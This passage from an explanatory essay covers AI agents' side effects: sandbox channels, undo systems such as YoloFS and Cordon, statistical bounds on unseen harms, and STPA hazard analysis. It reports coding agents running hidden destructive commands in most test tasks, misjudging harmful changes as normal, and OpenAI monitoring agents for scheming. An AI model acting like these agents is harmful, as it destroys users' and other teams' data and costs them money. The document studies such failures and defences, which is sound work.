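A person can also prevent a side effect without teaching the agent anything. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), the agent plans its task and shows a few sample runs to a "designer", usually the user. The designer estimates the harm and chooses the change to the surroundings with the highest

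reduction in harm − cost of the change.

The agent then plans again. If it can no longer do its task well enough, the designer reverses the change and tries another. For the box-pushing robot, the designer might cover the rug with a protective sheet. The robot can then follow the same route, and its model doesn't need to include the rug.

In simulations with 24 possible changes, the method needed at most five sample runs to find one that prevented the side effects without making the robot's task take longer. Learning from up to 500 pieces of feedback did not prevent the side effects, partly because the robot's model left out the relevant features. But the simulated designer already had a model of the harm, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice it.

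Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about two imagined products, with 180 usable responses for each. About 74% said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% said they would install a pothole sensor for a self-driving car. More than 60% of those willing to use each item said they would pay for it, at $10 for the sheet and $50 for the sensor. People may do less in practice than they say they would.

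On the shared server, the best designer would be an engineer on the other team, who knows about the weekly job. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that some agent will delete the cache folder. Making the folder read-only for other teams would then prevent an expected loss of

0.05 × $864 = $43.20.

If the change costs $10 of the engineer's time, it is worth making. The agent's delete command would then fail, and the error message would give the agent a reason to ask who needs the folder.

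## Isolation and undo

Making the cache folder read-only would protect the weekly job even if the agent didn't know the job existed. Broader assurances, such as "nothing outside this boundary could change" and "I can put back everything I changed", could in principle also cover effects that the agent's model leaves out, because they don't mention any particular effect. But each depends on assumptions about the environment, and somebody has to know that those assumptions are true.

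### Nothing outside this boundary could change

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The argument that a sandbox protects everything outside it goes as follows:

1. The agent can affect things outside the boundary only through channels, such as files, network connections and bills.
2. The engineer's list of channels is complete.
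3. Every channel on the list is closed.
4. So nothing outside the boundary could change.

The argument for isolation doesn't require a list of the things outside the sandbox. An agent that can't write to the shared disk can't delete a cache stored there, no matter who uses it. But the list of channels to block comes from someone's model of the computer, usually that of the engineer who built the sandbox.

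The computer scientist Butler Lampson studied an early version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without it sending the data to the program's owner. Any effect that an outsider can observe can carry information, so Lampson's list of possible leaks is also a list of ways an isolated program can affect the outside. It includes files and messages, but also the bill for running the program and the program's effect on the speed of other programs. Lampson concluded that securing a system requires listing and blocking every channel, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all.

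Consider an agent on the shared server, in a sandbox with its own copy of the files and no network access except to its language model. It can still affect people outside in at least three ways:

- *Processor time.* The agent runs tests that occupy half of the server's processors. A job that normally uses all of them for three hours now takes up to six.
- *A shared budget.* The agent's team has $1,000 a month for AI models, and the agent spends $700 of it on one long task. Colleagues run out of money before the end of the month.
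- *A shared rate limit.* The model's provider accepts 1,000 requests a minute from the whole company. The agent sends 950, and the company's customer-service chatbot, which needs 200, starts to fail.

Lampson's remedy was to let the customer, rather than the program, determine what goes into such channels. A modern equivalent is a cap, such as four processors, $20 and 50 requests a minute. A cap protects other users even if nobody knows who they are. However, other programs can still lose up to four processors, and engineers can only cap resources they have thought of. Closing these channels completely can also be impractical. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in 1975 that a system could close off files and bills with little slowdown, but that closing channels such as system load would slow it down unreasonably.

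Isolation also has to end for the agent's work to be useful. The sandboxed agent can delete its own copy of the cache folder, but the real disk stays full. Once someone repeats the deletion on the real server, the weekly job is no better protected than it would have been without the sandbox. The agent's report leaves the sandbox too, and it can mislead the user even if no files leave.

### I can put back everything I changed

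The argument for undo has different premises:

1. The record contains every change that the agent made.
2. For each change, some action restores the earlier state.
3. Nobody acted on any of the changes before the reversal.
4. So reversing the changes leaves everything as if the agent had never acted.

According to *POLAR* (2026), an action in classical AI planning is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the initial state. This definition covers only the second premise, and it depends on what the planner's model includes in a "state". If the model includes mailboxes but not what people have read, deleting a sent email from every mailbox counts as a full reversal.

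A sent email leaves a complete record in the sender's outbox, but the recipient may have already acted on it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call the general problem "phantom compensation". In their example, an agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it. None of the six agent systems they compared controls how outsiders react.

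If a malicious program reads a password and sends it to an attacker, no file changes, so an undo system that records only file changes has nothing to reverse. Setting a new password prevents further logins with the old one but doesn't recover what the attacker has already copied.

A payment can fail the test because the agent doesn't know whether it went through. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that pays an invoice and gets no reply. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment went through, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it asks for a refund, it may receive money it never paid. The agent can't find out whether it paid unless the payment service offers a way to check, such as a status request. Even a correct and full refund doesn't undo a rent payment that bounced because the account ran short in the meantime.

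On the shared server, restoring the cache folder would have undone all the harm if done before the weekly job next ran, but afterward it would have brought back only the data. Undo therefore has a deadline, which only someone who knows about the job can identify.

### How YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues studied public complaints about coding agents, then built YoloFS, a filesystem that combines undo with some isolation. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the real files, so it handles every file access, whichever command makes it.

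*Staging* keeps the agent's changes away from the real files. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. It also keeps a map of what to show the agent at each location, so a file the agent deletes disappears from its view but remains available to programs outside YoloFS. At the end, the user reviews the files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

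*Snapshots* let the agent correct itself along the way. After each command, YoloFS marks the current point in its journal of changes and shows the agent which files the command affected. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

*Permission by path* deals with actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret. The user attaches rules to locations, such as "allow", "deny", or "ask". A rule for a folder covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. When a command tries to open a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the command until the user answers, and refuses access if no answer comes in time.

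Zhong and colleagues illustrate all three with an agent that builds a program containing a malicious component. The component tries to read the user's private login key, and YoloFS blocks the attempt when the user says no. It also edits the user's settings, but only in the staged copy. The agent sees both events in the summary, goes back to the previous snapshot, and builds the program with a different component.

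YoloFS gives good reason to accept the premises of the undo argument for files. It records every change, keeps the originals, and prevents outside programs from acting on changes before the user commits them. Git, the version-control program that most developers use, tracks only selected files in a project, and an agent can delete its records. But YoloFS doesn't stage emails, payments or changes to a remote database.

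This protection can come with fewer interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 for Claude Code alone.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents would notice damage, Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did something destructive. For example, a "lint" command, which should only check code for errors, deleted source files. Some commands were scripts that the agent could easily read first. In others, the destructive code was beneath several layers of scripts or inside compiled programs.

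The researchers tested four coding agents, then ran one of them, Claude Code, again with YoloFS. They gave it no extra instruction to look for damage.

| Agent | What happened in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Did the damage in 10, asked the user first in 1 |
| GitHub's Copilot | Did the damage in 10, asked the user first in 1 |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Did the damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |
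| OpenAI's Codex | Asked in all 11 to run the command outside its sandbox |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Reversed the changes in 8, accepted them in 3 |

Codex's question showed the user the command but not its effects, so the user would have had little reason to refuse.

Claude Code used the same language model with and without YoloFS, so the improvement came from seeing the effects and being able to reverse them. In the lint task, the agent didn't have the program's source code. It saw that the command had deleted two files, reasoned that this was unusual for linting, and rolled back the change. Its environment model had left out the deletion when it ran the command, but it learned of the deletion from the summary while the real files were still intact.

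In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and judged them normal. A "deploy" script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but treated it as part of deployment. An "install" command replaced the user's settings with defaults, which the agent called "safe and expected for a dependency installation". A "config-fix" command reset two settings files, and the agent assumed this was the fix.

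The agent had a list of these three effects, so its model no longer left them out, but it failed to recognize the harm, like the robot that scratched a wall and saw nothing wrong with it. The lint and deploy commands both deleted source files, but deletion is unusual for a linter and could plausibly be part of deployment. The agent seems to have judged each effect by whether it fitted the command's purpose. To judge the deploy script correctly, it also had to know that the user still wanted the original folder, which a list of changed files doesn't show.

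The cache deletion is more like these three cases than the other eight. The summary would list the deletion of a 240 GB folder, which is what the task called for. The user could still reject the deletion but doesn't know about the weekly job either. Zhong and colleagues showed that users would have had the chance to reject the harmful changes, but did not show that they would have done so. The projects also contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to notice. A long session on a real project could produce a list of thousands of changes.

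Staging the deletion would still delay its effects, since the weekly job could read the real folder until the user committed the change. If the company logged which programs opened the folder that week, the log would include the job. The disk would stay nearly full for the week, so this works only if the user can wait.

### Transactions for databases and cloud services

Databases have long been able to hold back or reverse a group of changes. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a change of state that happens completely or not at all, survives failures, and is correct. Several research groups now apply this idea to agents.

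*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The system makes local changes in a shadow copy and holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox. It also tracks which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. When the task is ready, the system checks everything together against a policy, then either commits the changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

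In one example, an agent investigates an outage by reading logs, summarizing them and preparing a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the logs that the message draws on contain a secret key. A check of the message alone could miss the key if the summary had reworded or encoded it, but Cordon can trace the message back to the logs.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows with planned violations, such as leaking a secret or deleting a large number of files. Without protection, the agent committed all 45 violations. Stand-ins for existing defenses stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed 5 too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. Approving every held action made tasks take 23% longer on average. Cordon's rules already covered these kinds of violations, so this result shows that the rules work better with a view of the whole task, not that they cover every harm.

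In a separate test of undo, Cordon left no differences in the files after reversing a failed step, and the task could resume in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command typically left 73 differences, and the task could not resume in any trial. Adding a command that removes leftover files allowed the task to resume in 12 of 15 trials. The three remaining failures involved changed file permissions, which Git had not fully recorded.

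Cordon's guarantees apply only to operations that pass through it and have effects it can observe. One of its rules limits mass deletion, so it might have stopped the server agent from deleting a folder with thousands of files. But a reviewer who saw only the folder's name and size could easily have approved the deletion.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use undo to let agents repair failures in cloud services. STRATUS measures how badly a service is doing with a severity score:

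severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. Before a repair, the system records the current state. An agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is no higher afterward, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them in order, starting with the latest. STRATUS refuses actions that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

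With GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 failures in one set of tests and 9 of 18 (50%) in another. The best competing agents fixed 6 of the 13 and 9.2% of the second set. On the first set, STRATUS fixed only two failures when it couldn't retry, and three when it could retry but not undo. Undo helped the agent fix failures as well as limit damage, because each new attempt started from a state that the last one hadn't made worse. The second result may overstate how well STRATUS works, since it solved eight of those problems with restarts, which might not work on persistent faults.

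The researchers prove that the severity score after each attempt never exceeds the initial score, assuming that undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time. The proof doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In their example, a bad repair raises the score from 15 to 30 before undo returns it to 15. Customers who used the service between the repair and the undo could have had worse service, and undo can't reverse the effect on them.

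The score also omits anything that doesn't trigger an alert, break a guarantee or disable a machine. If deleting the cache folder cleared a disk-space alert, the score would fall and STRATUS would keep the change. Moving the folder to backup storage would preserve the data but wouldn't prevent the main problem, because the other team's job would still look in the old location, find nothing, and download the data 40 times.

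### Compensating actions

A transaction can keep its changes hidden until the end only if nobody else needs the data in the meantime. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed an alternative for long tasks, which otherwise hold up shorter ones. A saga is a series of smaller transactions, each with a compensating transaction that can make up for it. If the saga fails partway through, the database runs the compensating transactions for the transactions it has finished.

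A compensating action responds to an effect but need not restore the original state. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Jim Gray gave drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile as examples of actions that can only be "compensated". The same is true of many ordinary actions by agents.

| Effect | Compensating action | What it doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|
| An email quotes the wrong price | Send a correction | Plans the customer made in between |
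| An agent leaks a password | Set a new password | The secrecy of files the attacker has copied |
| An agent pays an invoice twice | Get a refund | The use of the money in the meantime |
| The other team gets an $864 bill | Move the cost to the agent's team | The company's $864 and the six hours |

True reversal needs only a record of the earlier state, so a filesystem can restore a file regardless of why anyone wants it, whereas compensation requires someone to identify who was affected and decide what would make up for the harm. For example, nobody can plan compensation for the download bill without first thinking of the weekly job.

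It is therefore better to hold back effects that can't be reversed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the refundable reservations immediately but holds the confirmation email until every booking has succeeded. If one fails, it cancels the others and discards the email. In a test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that the agent shouldn't have sent and released all 500 valid ones. These results depend on developers labeling each tool's effects correctly. A hotel can also see a reservation before Atomix cancels it, and may have turned away another guest because of it.

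An agent sometimes has to affect its environment to learn what it needs. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating for a user can't learn the other side's reaction without sending an offer. In other cases, the agent can ask for the information first. In their example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. When it finds that the total is too high, it cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Price quotes would have revealed the problem before the agent spent anything.

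Agents get little information about which actions they can reverse. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that used the Model Context Protocol and found that the protocol's standard labels cannot describe a compensating action, which offsets the effects of an earlier one. The simpler "destructive" label was present and applicable for only 12.9% of the tools. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that developers classify actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and require explicit authorization for the last kind.

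### Which effects each assurance reaches

Isolation and undo protect some of the five groups of effects much better than others.

| Group | "Nothing outside could change" | "I can put back everything I changed" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | Covers files outside the boundary; covers processor time and rate limits only up to a cap | Covers stored data, but not time that others spent waiting |
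| Other users | Covers harm through closed channels | Covers their files if they haven't yet used the changed versions |
| Downstream services | Covers them until someone applies the agent's work outside | Covers them only until they next run |
| Budgets | Covers spending above a cap | Covers refundable purchases, but not fees or the cost of running the agent |
| People's beliefs and relations | Covers messages that the boundary blocks, but not the agent's own report | Doesn't cover them; a correction can only compensate |

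Isolation and undo work best together because undo can't reverse every side effect. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the time and computing that an agent has used as unrecoverable, but a budget cap can limit their use in advance. Undoing a message almost always comes too late to reverse its effect on people's beliefs, so the useful protection is to hold the message until someone has reviewed it.

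If the server agent had staged its deletion, it could have written, "Until you commit this, every other program can still read the folder." That would have been true for the weekly job, even though the agent didn't know the job existed. Once the user committed the deletion, the job could no longer read the folder, and the user would have no more reason than before to expect a bill.

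## Estimating the rate of surprises from past actions

A record of past actions can help estimate how often an agent causes harms that nobody can name in advance. Suppose a company's agents have cleaned up disks 600 times over six months. Someone can count how many of those clean-ups hurt anybody. The count can include harms that no agent represented, because it depends on what happened rather than on an agent's model. Earlier examples assumed a 5% risk of hidden harm, and calling an action "safe" did not change that risk. A good record could replace the assumed figure with a measured one.

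### Six hundred clean-ups without harm

Suppose first that none of the 600 clean-ups did any harm. The true rate of harm could still be above zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point to surgeons, some of whom claimed series of operations with no deaths or complications.

Let p be the chance that any one clean-up does harm. If the clean-ups are independent, the chance that n of them all do no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

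(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n.

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. For 600 clean-ups, the bound is 3/600 = 0.5%, or 1 in 200. If the true rate were higher than that, 600 clean-ups without a surprise would happen less than 5% of the time.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in a 1983 article. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) reports that with more than 30 cases, the rule agrees with the exact limit to within about a percentage point.

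The rule of three's upper bound is a poor best guess of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from the 1983 article, in which a new contrast agent for medical scans had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but the old contrast agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and there was no reason to expect the new one to be twelve times worse. When Winkler and colleagues started from a belief centered on the old rate, their estimate after the 167 patients was 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%. The estimate depends heavily on that starting belief, and few companies have enough experience with AI agents' hidden harms to justify one.

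A high estimate isn't always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of these statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if the test's false-alarm rate was set at the rule of three's limit, and 5.3% if it was set at the statisticians' best estimate. Similarly, an engineer who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a monitor will be slower to believe its first alarm.

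### The chance of a new kind of surprise

The simple form of the rule of three applies only while the record contains no harm. It also leaves out harmless surprises, which are useful evidence about what else an agent might be overlooking.

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, asked how likely the next animal in a random sample is to belong to a species not yet seen. The answer, which Good credited largely to Alan Turing, is approximately

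n₁ / N,

where n₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and N is the number of animals in the sample. This is the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose some of the 600 harmless clean-ups had results the agent didn't predict, such as setting off a disk alert or making a program rebuild its index. Most clean-ups brought no surprise, and these together count as one very common "species". If 12 kinds of surprise each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next clean-up brings a new kind is about 12/600 = 2%.

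This works because any clean-up in the record can be treated as if it came after the other 599. Its result would then have been new only if its kind appeared once in the record, which is true of 12 of the 600 clean-ups. The next clean-up is in almost the same position, coming after 600 others instead of 599, so it should bring something new about as often.

A clean-up can also cause several surprises at once. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) shows that in that case the same formula estimates the average number of new kinds of surprise per action.

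The estimate can distinguish between records that look equally good by other measures. Another team's agents might have had just as many surprises, but all of three familiar kinds that the team can prepare for. The first team's agents are still having surprises of kinds nobody has seen before. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) warns against confusing the ordinary rate of failure with the rate at which new kinds of failure appear.

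*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme treated each path through a program's code as a species and fuzzed six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly little bias and improved as the tests went on, even though the fuzzer didn't choose its inputs at random. This is encouraging evidence that the method works outside ecology. However, a fuzzer records each input's path immediately, whereas the download bill in the shared-server case reached another team days later.

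*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no test has exposed an error so far, the Good–Turing figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test will. The first error would be something new, and most new things are not errors. Likewise, the 2% is an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next clean-up does the first harm. It is looser here than the rule of three's 0.5% because it also covers new surprises that do no harm.

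The 2% is itself uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case squared error is about 0.61/N to 0.62/N, which for 600 actions means a typical error of about 3.2 percentage points. The error is smaller when most actions are uneventful. A common approximation is

√(n₁ + 2n₂ − n₁²/N) / N,

where n₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. With five such kinds, the typical error is about 0.8 points, so the true figure could easily be 1% or 3%.

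If no kind appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, and one of the confidence intervals in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) also shrinks to zero. This does not prove that nothing new can happen. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can estimate the unseen share reliably for every possible population.

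The estimate also depends on how people sort the surprises. If a reviewer treats "another team's job slowed down" and "another team's job failed" as one kind, two kinds seen once each become one kind seen twice. The company should therefore set its categories before it counts, because otherwise a manager could merge categories to lower the estimate.

### Harms that nobody notices

The bound of 0.5% assumes that somebody noticed every harm and traced it to the clean-up. Suppose instead that each harm has only a 40% chance of entering the record. A clean-up then produces a *recorded* harm with probability 0.4p, and the bound becomes

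p ≈ 3 / (600 × 0.4) = 1.25%,

or 1 in 80. If the company notices only 10% of harms, the bound is 5%.

Any harm from recent actions may also not be visible yet. If some harms take two months to appear, the last 200 clean-ups shouldn't count yet, and the bound rises from 1.25% to about 1.9%.

A single detection rate can be misleading if the company never detects some types of harm. It might notice 80% of broken programs but never connect a high cloud bill or a damaged reputation with an agent. If each type makes up half of all harms, the overall rate is 40%, but a clean record is no evidence about how often the second type occurs. The company also can't know that the split is even, because it has never recorded a harm of the second type.

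User feedback can help reveal some harms. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses to find unexpected misbehavior from users' responses. But in the shared-server case, the user was satisfied, and the people hurt by the deletion never spoke to the agent.

The company can measure part of its detection rate by planting harmless faults. For example, it could have an agent slow down a scheduled test job in 50 places and count how many of the slowdowns are recorded in the incident log with the right cause. This works for technical faults but not for harms such as damaged reputations, which the company shouldn't cause just to test whether anyone complains.

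### Changes in the agent and its work

The method predicts the future from the past, so it requires the agent, its tasks and its surroundings to stay much the same. But companies often update their models. If the server agents get a new model every month, only 100 of the 600 clean-ups were done by the current one, and those alone give a bound of 3/(100 × 0.4) = 7.5%.

Counting clean-ups by an older model is risky, even though a new model is usually better. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is risky even for ordinary software, where a typical repair changes far less than a new language model does. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. The owner has to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble to be confident in it.

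New models can also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access to the model.

An agent's work changes as people come to trust it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people new to Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. People may stop checking every command because the agent has a clean record, but a record from when they did check is weak evidence about what happens after they stop.

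The environment can change while the agent stays the same. The other team could add its weekly job the day after the six-hundredth clean-up. The agent's own work can also slowly change the environment. Teams that have lost shared files may start to keep private copies, which fill the disk and lead to more clean-ups.

### Actions that share a cause

The derivation multiplies probabilities as if each clean-up were a separate trial. But harms from jobs the agent can't see cluster on particular servers. If the 600 clean-ups took place on only six servers, the company has something closer to six observations than 600. Six is too few for the 3/n shortcut, but the exact formula gives

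1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%.

So as many as 39% of the company's servers could have a hidden job, even if such a job would certainly have shown up as a recorded harm. Model updates create the same problem, because one new blind spot can affect every server at once.

Social effects can also violate independence by building up. An agent that sends outside partners one unnecessary invitation does little harm, but after fifty, the partners may stop reading the company's mail. The first 49 would appear in the record as harmless, and the fiftieth is no different from the others, so no single action has a "rate of harm" that the formula could estimate.

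### Which past actions count as similar

Even with a stable agent and full records, somebody has to decide which actions are "like this one". Statisticians call the chosen group the reference class. Suppose that only 60 of the 600 clean-ups involved folders that other teams could read. For those 60, the bound is

3 / (60 × 0.4) = 12.5%,

or 1 in 8. The same deletion therefore belongs to one class with a bound of 1 in 80 and to another with a bound of 1 in 8.

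The choice can change what the agent should do. In the earlier example, asking the other teams cost $10 and had an 80% chance of revealing an $864 harm if there was one. At a risk of 1.25%, asking is worth $8.64, slightly less than it costs. At 12.5%, it is worth $86.40. Both risks are upper bounds, so both of these values are too.

A narrower class isn't always better, since a description that fits the cache folder exactly will match almost no other case. Littlewood and Strigini found no general solution to this problem for software. They say no convincing measure of similarity exists for deciding, for example, whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically.

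One reasonable approach is to divide an agent's record by features that plausibly affect hidden harm, such as who else can read a folder, before looking at the results. The harness can check folder permissions even if the agent never considers them. An agent whose model doesn't distinguish shared folders from private ones would put both in one broad class and report that class's reassuringly low rate of surprises.

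### Rare catastrophes

Suppose that one clean-up in 100,000 destroys the only copy of a company's records, at a cost of $50 million. Averaged over all clean-ups, that is $500 each, far more than the $10.80 that a 1.25% chance of the $864 bill would cost. Yet the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 600 clean-ups is

(1 − 0.00001)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

The clean record is almost as likely with this danger as without it, so it provides almost no evidence that the danger is absent. The problem is the small number of clean-ups rather than detection, since everyone would notice such a loss. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean-ups without a catastrophe, or 250 years at 100 a month.

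Littlewood and Strigini examined an extreme version of this problem. Regulators required certain catastrophic failures in civil aircraft to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. That sounds excessive, but over 30 years a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. If an observer starts with no other information and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

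t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. So an observer would have to watch a program run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because common faults tend to appear first and the ones that remain are rare. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the expected time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

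Other evidence, such as a good record with similar products or a mathematical proof about the design, can add confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that each source has limits and that even combined they fall far short of supporting a claim of one in a billion. They suggest arranging the software's surroundings so that it doesn't have to be that reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, assessors could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. For a company server, a backup that the agent can't reach would provide similar protection.

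In *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (2011), the same two researchers stressed that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, and doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results would notice every failure. An agent could likewise run 300,000 clean-ups on a simulated server in a short time, but if the server's builders left out the weekly job, all 300,000 would look harmless.

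### Who could give this assurance

Under the conditions above, the company could include a line in the agent's report such as "Actions like this have caused unforeseen harm in fewer than 1 in 80 cases." A more careful version would add that the company knows of no harm in 600 cases, that it assumes it notices 40% of harms, and that the bound has 95% confidence. The figure is a rate for similar actions as a group, not for this particular folder, but it covers some harms that the agent couldn't have named, which a list of the agent's checks can't do.

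The server agent couldn't estimate the rate of surprises alone, because its session ended before the weekly job ran and it doesn't remember what other agents did. The company that runs the server could make a better estimate, because it can see both the agents' logs and the complaints from every team. The company that makes the agent sees far more actions but usually doesn't learn how they affected its customers' systems.

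Public data from 2025 and 2026 show the same division. The collections of user complaints described earlier count harms but not the actions that went well. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, of which about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared irreversible, but didn't record whether they caused harm. If someone had reliably followed up all 8,000 and found no harm, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 2,700 on the rate of harm among such calls. Anthropic also can't reliably link separate requests into one session, and it couldn't tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated.

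OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents provides a count of events and a total number of runs, but the events aren't side effects. The company monitored tens of millions of agent runs over five months, IT Brief UK reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them in deliberate tests, and none in real use triggered the most severe alert. For ten million runs, the rule of three would put the rate of the most severe alerts below 3 in 10 million. But the alerts are for misaligned behavior, such as scheming, so an agent that deletes a shared cache in good faith wouldn't set one off.

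OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is useful evidence that the monitor detects what employees notice, but both the monitor and the employees could miss delayed damage.

A company can build a better record without waiting for complaints. It could pick 240 clean-ups at random and, two months after each one, ask every team with access to the server whether anything had broken or become more expensive. If this method would detect nearly any harm and the teams reported none, the bound would still be 3/240 = 1.25%, but it would no longer depend on a guess that the company notices 40% of harms.

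## System-theoretic hazard analysis of an agent's surroundings

Hazard analysis looks for ways that a system could cause harm before it does so, whereas asking a company's teams about past clean-ups reveals only harm that has already happened. Engineers use it for aircraft, railways and power plants. One form, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits AI agents because it examines what a decision-maker believes as well as which parts might break. Nancy Leveson of MIT has been developing STPA since 2004, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out its steps in a handbook for engineers.

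### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Two older methods focus mainly on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each component could fail and trace the consequences for the whole system. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

Leveson and Thomas argue that many modern accidents involve no broken component. In one of their examples, a car-rental company in Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The devices worked as their designers intended, but when customers took the cars onto ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices. The ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could clear the disabled cars from the decks.

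The same is true of the shared-server case. The delete command removed the folder the agent named, the weekly job fetched the files it was missing, and the cloud company charged its normal price. A careful engineer using FMEA might still have listed "folder missing" as a failure of the job's input, but only if the analysis included the job.

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organization, sends commands to a process and gets feedback on what happened. Together, the controllers have to keep the system within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when a limit is missing or the controllers don't enforce one.

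### The process model

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its representation of the system it controls. For an AI agent, this is its environment model. A controller can follow its rules perfectly and still cause a loss if its process model is wrong.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. Sensors in the legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

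The handbook lists four ways in which a process model can go wrong:

- The controller receives incorrect feedback, as on the lander.
- The controller receives correct feedback but misreads or ignores it.
- The feedback arrives late or not at all.
- The system has no way to provide the feedback.

The server agent received no feedback about other teams' jobs because it never asked for a list of them and nothing in its setup sent it one. Thomas (2024) points out in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* that a controller may start with a default belief and keep it when no feedback arrives. The agent's belief that nobody else used the folder was a default of this kind.

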